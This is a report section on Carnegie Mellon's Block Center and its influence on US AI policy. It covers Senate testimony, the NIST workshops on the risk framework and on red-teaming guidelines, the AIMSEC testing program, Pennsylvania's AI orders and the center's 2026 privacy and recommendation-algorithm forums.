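The lack of information about what happens to workers is also a national problem, and one of the main concerns of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a 2024 National Academies report. Tom Mitchell, one of the center's advisers, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson chaired the committee that wrote it, though the report is not the center's work. The committee expected AI to change the demand for many kinds of expertise, but thought the results would depend partly on how people chose to use it. It also wanted the government to collect better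 data on work, and to collect it faster, with help from private companies.

The hotel studies are a small example of the committee's point about choice, since a contract changed how much control the same app had over a housekeeper's day. The Workforce Supply Chains project uses the sort of private data the committee had in mind, such as job advertisements and résumés. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the committee's account of what AI can and can't do is out of date, but its advice on data has held up better. For the Pennsylvania courses, even a simple record of each person's job and pay a year later would show more than the number who gained skills.

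## Advising federal and state governments on AI

In fall 2023, three professors who led the center or its Responsible AI Initiative advised US senators on AI within six weeks of one another. Krishnan spoke about transparency, Rayid Ghani about how governments buy AI, and Jodi Forlizzi about workers. All three cited a policy memo from the initiative, so their advice drew partly on the center's work. Many of their requests reappeared in a Senate roadmap in May 2024, usually in weaker form.

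### Before the Senate

In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, written testimony to a consumer protection subcommittee, Krishnan (2023) asked Congress to require every federal agency to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when it designs, buys or runs an AI system. He was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee at the time, but told the senators he wasn't speaking for it.

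Krishnan also wanted every AI model that produces content, including open-source models, to label its output with a watermark and a record of its origin, and he wanted a tool that could detect the label. This would be hard to enforce for open-source models, because people who run them on their own computers can often remove the labeling. He acknowledged that text was still difficult to watermark.

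For uses such as health care, hiring and criminal justice, he asked that developers document where their training data came from, what rights they had to it and how they had checked it for bias. An outside auditor would verify this documentation, as accountants verify financial statements. A separate report would show that the whole system had passed tests before anyone used it.

Finally, Krishnan asked Congress for a rapid response team to record AI failures, test models and recommend fixes. He modeled it on the computer emergency response team, or CERT, that the government set up in the late 1980s. He wanted the new team built through existing federally funded research centers. One of these is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT, so his university stood to gain, though it also had decades of relevant experience. The institute announced an AI security response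 team late in 2023, so part of the idea went ahead without a new law.

Forlizzi spoke on October 24 at one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which were discussions rather than committee hearings. She drew on her research with hotel housekeepers. The other participants included the investor Marc Andreessen and the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. *Statement to the US Senate* (Forlizzi, 2023) and the university's news release list her as the center's faculty lead for responsible AI, but the center's short notice of the briefing lists her only as a professor of computer science.

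She asked the senators to involve workers in designing AI, fund digital literacy training and support research on developing AI that works for workers. One of her examples was a delivery robot that did the same job in two hospital wings with identical layouts. Staff caring for cancer patients saw it very differently from staff caring for new mothers because their work was different.

Forlizzi also told the senators that nearly 85% of companies' AI projects fail before deployment. The reference she gave, probably by mistake, was a New York Times story about layoffs at Amazon, which leaves the figure without a usable source.

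The roadmap came from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the forums. It recommended subjects for other senators to consider and had no legal force.

| What the professors asked for in 2023 | What the roadmap recommended in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Require labels on AI-generated content | Consider a law that encourages companies to provide information about a piece of content's origin |
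| Require audited documentation of training data | Evaluate whether developers should have to disclose more about their data |
| Create a rapid response team | Explore the need for a center where companies and government share information about AI risks |
| Bring workers into the design of AI | Encourage efforts to consult unions, employers and others |
| Set standards for the AI that agencies buy | Ensure appropriate testing of AI in federal procurement |

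In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have required federal agencies to use the NIST framework, as Krishnan had requested. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

The similarities in the table don't show who persuaded whom, because more than 150 experts took part in the nine forums and several union leaders were making Forlizzi's argument. An officer of UNITE HERE attended the workforce forum on November 1. Schumer ended that session by saying that workers should be "front and center" in AI development (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*). Forlizzi's research provided some evidence for this position, but the unions would have argued for it anyway.

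### The workshops with NIST

The framework that Krishnan wanted agencies to use has four parts. "Govern" covers an organization's rules and responsibilities for AI. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. For example, a hotel that uses an app to assign rooms to housekeepers could put one manager in charge of the app, list the ways it could overwork housekeepers, count how often it sends them between floors, and then change the settings.

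NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for voluntary use in January 2023, after consulting many organizations and some of the Block Center's faculty. In July, the center and NIST held a two-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon on how to put the framework into practice. The center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a white paper by six of the initiative's faculty and staff, reports on the discussions.

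The cases came from banks, hotels, cities and human services. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used an AI tool to help allocate about 800 beds among close to 1,000 homeless people. The county had hired outside reviewers to check the tool for fairness and kept people involved in its decisions. The paper calls this a potential use of the "govern" function. Its other cases also describe potential uses, and it doesn't compare the county's results before and after using the framework. The workshop helped people understand NIST's guidance, but there is no sign that it changed the guidance.

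In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required NIST to write guidelines on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately probing an AI system for failures. The center and the K&L Gates Initiative invited researchers, company staff and a NIST official to the second workshop, on February 23, 2024, to discuss what those guidelines should say.

Hoda Heidari presented her group's review of six red-teaming exercises by technology companies. According to the Block Center's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the companies often had vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behavior. Some used subject experts as testers, some used members of the public, and some used language models. The companies varied in how much of their findings they published, and they often didn't explain how they had fixed the problems.

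"We red-teamed the model" could describe an afternoon's work by a few employees or months of work by outside specialists. Heidari proposed that testers state beforehand exactly what they are testing, what kind of attacker they have in mind and what would count as success. Under the proposal, they would also record how much time, computing power and access they had, and plan how to fix what they find. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether testers found no problems because the system is safe or because they didn't look hard enough.

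NIST released draft guidance on the misuse of AI models on July 26, 2024, the order's deadline for the red-teaming guidelines. The workshop may have influenced NIST's thinking, but a consortium of more than 200 organizations was helping the agency with such tasks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST had already described its guidelines under the order as voluntary, so companies had never been obliged to follow them.

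### AIMSEC

The university's relationship with NIST outlasted the order. On September 24, 2024, the agency had awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million for AIMSEC, two and a half times what the center's seed fund spent from 2019 to 2024. AIMSEC is separate from the Block Center, which describes itself as a "key partner" in it. Krishnan was the main link between them. He is still AIMSEC's research director but no longer runs the center, so the center can claim less credit for AIMSEC's recent work than for the original award.

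AIMSEC tries to make AI testing more scientific. Its approach is to define what a system is for, test the model on existing data, red-team it, and finally study its effects on the people who use it. The last step matters because a model that does well on stored medical records can still fail in a clinic if the doctors ignore it.

In the fall of 2025 AIMSEC held webinars on evaluating AI in general, in finance and in health care. In September 2026 it introduced MARS, an open-source environment for testing AI systems. In October it organized a workshop with Microsoft Research on evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The organizers planned for 120 participants from companies, universities, government and civil society.

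AIMSEC also credits itself with a lot of research by affiliated professors. Its *Publications* list includes a 2025 report that Heidari co-wrote on what AI red-teaming can learn from cybersecurity, which continues the subject of the 2024 workshop. It also includes a paper on using job advertisements to study the workforce, which has much less to do with testing AI. The list is therefore a better guide to who is connected to AIMSEC than to what the federal money paid for.

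Krishnan has returned to the idea behind his rapid response team. In October 2026, he and two colleagues proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The network would help organizations that can't afford their own tests and pass confirmed findings to CERT's platform for handling software vulnerabilities. The government would have to accept and pay for the network, but the university still has access to the right officials. NIST (2026) listed Carnegie Mellon in March 2026 among the partners with formal agreements to work with its AI testing center.

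### What a government can demand as a buyer

Governments buy a lot of AI, and they can set conditions on those tools without first passing a law for the whole industry, because a company can ignore a voluntary framework but not a term in a contract it has signed. At a September 14, 2023, hearing, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Discusses How To Govern The Acquisition of AI* (2023).

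The best time for a government to set conditions on an AI tool is before buying it. At the July 2023 workshop, participants discussed a tool that helped a city decide which roads to repair first. City employees noticed that it tended to favor the wealthiest neighborhoods, but the developers refused to share their code. If the city had made an independent test a condition of the purchase, it could have found the problem before it paid.

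The workshop's white paper suggests that other agencies copy the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, but it links to a program for approving drones. That program checks a drone's parts and security, which is quite different from checking whether software treats neighborhoods fairly.

Ghani went into much more detail at the September hearing, arguing in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023) that agencies often look for "AI" before defining the problem they want to solve. An agency that wants to match unemployed people with training courses should start with the result it wants, such as more people in work, and then ask whether AI would help.

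He also argued that buying AI forces a government to state its values. A lending system can turn down someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who won't. Loan officers weigh these mistakes in their heads, and not always in the same way, but a developer has to put numbers on them. Suppose that a bad loan does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and that an applicant's chance of defaulting is *p*. Refusing the loan does less expected harm when

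*k* × *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

If making a loan that goes unpaid is as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, the system should refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 50%. If the unpaid loan is four times as bad, the cutoff falls to 20%, and the system turns away many more people. When the contract doesn't say how to weigh the two mistakes, the vendor decides. Ghani wanted policymakers and the people affected to make that choice.

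He recommended that agencies buy systems for specific uses and ask every vendor a common set of questions, including whom the system fails and how it compares with the people now making the decisions. He also wanted training for procurement staff, and warned against long contracts and systems that make it hard to export data. He suggested that agencies could begin by getting help from universities. His own university would be an obvious choice to provide it, but most agencies would need some outside help.

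By January 2024, the committee had made federal procurement of AI its next big focus, according to Nextgov's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024). That June, Peters and Senator Thom Tillis introduced a bill requiring agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying it. The committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

In 2024, the White House budget office issued guidance on buying AI that directed agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and the version that replaced it in April 2025 kept that aim. This matches Ghani's warning about contracts and data. But a 2022 law had already required the office to address AI contracts, so his testimony was at most one influence among many.

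*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, a later study by Nari Johnson, Heidari and colleagues, found that cities often acquired AI outside the usual purchasing process, where better questions in a formal tender would not help. An employee might use a free tool, for example, or a vendor might add AI to software that the city already had. The study drew on interviews with fewer than 20 employees in seven US cities.

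The study's sample is too small to show how often this happens across the country, but it does show that a city needs to review new features and free tools as well as large purchases. The center probably paid for some of this research, since its list of seed grants includes a project by Heidari's team on how cities buy AI.

### Pennsylvania

The center's closest involvement in a government decision came during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, Governor Tom Wolf's administration worked with Carnegie Mellon on a dashboard that helped it compare the health risks and economic benefits of reopening different parts of Pennsylvania. Officials had an immediate use for it because they had to decide within weeks which counties could reopen. The governor still made the decisions, and the state also used other measures, including a target for new cases, so the dashboard cannot be credited with the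 lives or jobs that the reopening plan saved.

In September 2023, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on state agencies' use of generative AI. The order set principles for that use and created a governing board of state officials to oversee it. This changed the rules at least for agencies under the governor's control. The center has offered the state workshops and student projects. These may help officials carry out the policy, but they don't mean the center wrote it.

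The state then tried ChatGPT with 175 employees and reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. That is a big saving, but it is based on employees' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. The trial, which the state ran with OpenAI, tested ChatGPT rather than the center's advice.

### The 2026 Tech Policy Forums

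The center also tries to reach people outside government. In 2024 it produced a voter's guide to generative AI, and in 2026 it began holding its Tech Policy Forums.

The first was about privacy. American companies generally rely on "notice and consent", in which they publish a privacy policy and treat a user's click as permission. The Block Center calls this a legal fiction in its summary of the forum, because people don't read the policies and manipulative designs push them to agree. Lorrie Cranor, one of the speakers, had earlier helped estimate that reading the policy of every website a person visited would take more than 200 hours a year. The center expects AI agents to make the problem worse by collecting data and making decisions on a user's behalf.

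The summary recommends putting the responsibility on companies. They would have to collect only the data they need, limit its use for new purposes and assess the risks of AI systems that use personal data. The law would prohibit manipulative designs and make large platforms and AI developers "information fiduciaries", which must act in their users' interests, much as a lawyer must act for a client. These duties would apply regardless of what users had clicked to accept.

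The main objection to such rules is that large companies can afford the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals. One group of economists found that after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have been abusing people's data, in which case removing them was part of the law's purpose. Paul Ohm, who spoke at the forum, has also argued that AI is making it much cheaper to comply with regulations, which would weaken the objection over time.

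The fiduciary duty has its own problem, which the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen described in 2019. A company that makes its money from advertising has to serve its shareholders, who profit when it learns more about its users, so it is hard to see how it could be loyal to both groups.

All 12 panelists at the privacy forum worked at universities, and nobody represented the companies that would have to follow the rules. That may be why the summary covers the costs so briefly. The Senate roadmap had also supported a federal privacy law with limits on data collection, but it listed consent among the subjects the law should address. The forum gave senators a reason to rely less on consent, which is not the same as getting them to change the bill.

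The second forum, in Washington that September, dealt with recommendation algorithms. The center described it as a nonpartisan place to look for policies that balance innovation with the public interest, but people disagree widely about which policies would do that. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* argues that most of the mandates lawmakers are considering would do more harm than good. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* also rejects blanket bans on personalized feeds, but it recommends that platforms design them for what users value in the long run.

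The second approach is harder to turn into law because checking whether a feed serves people's long-term interests would require data from the platform and an agreed way to measure those interests. A regulator can easily check whether an app offers a date-ordered feed, but a law that required only that option wouldn't help people who never change the default.
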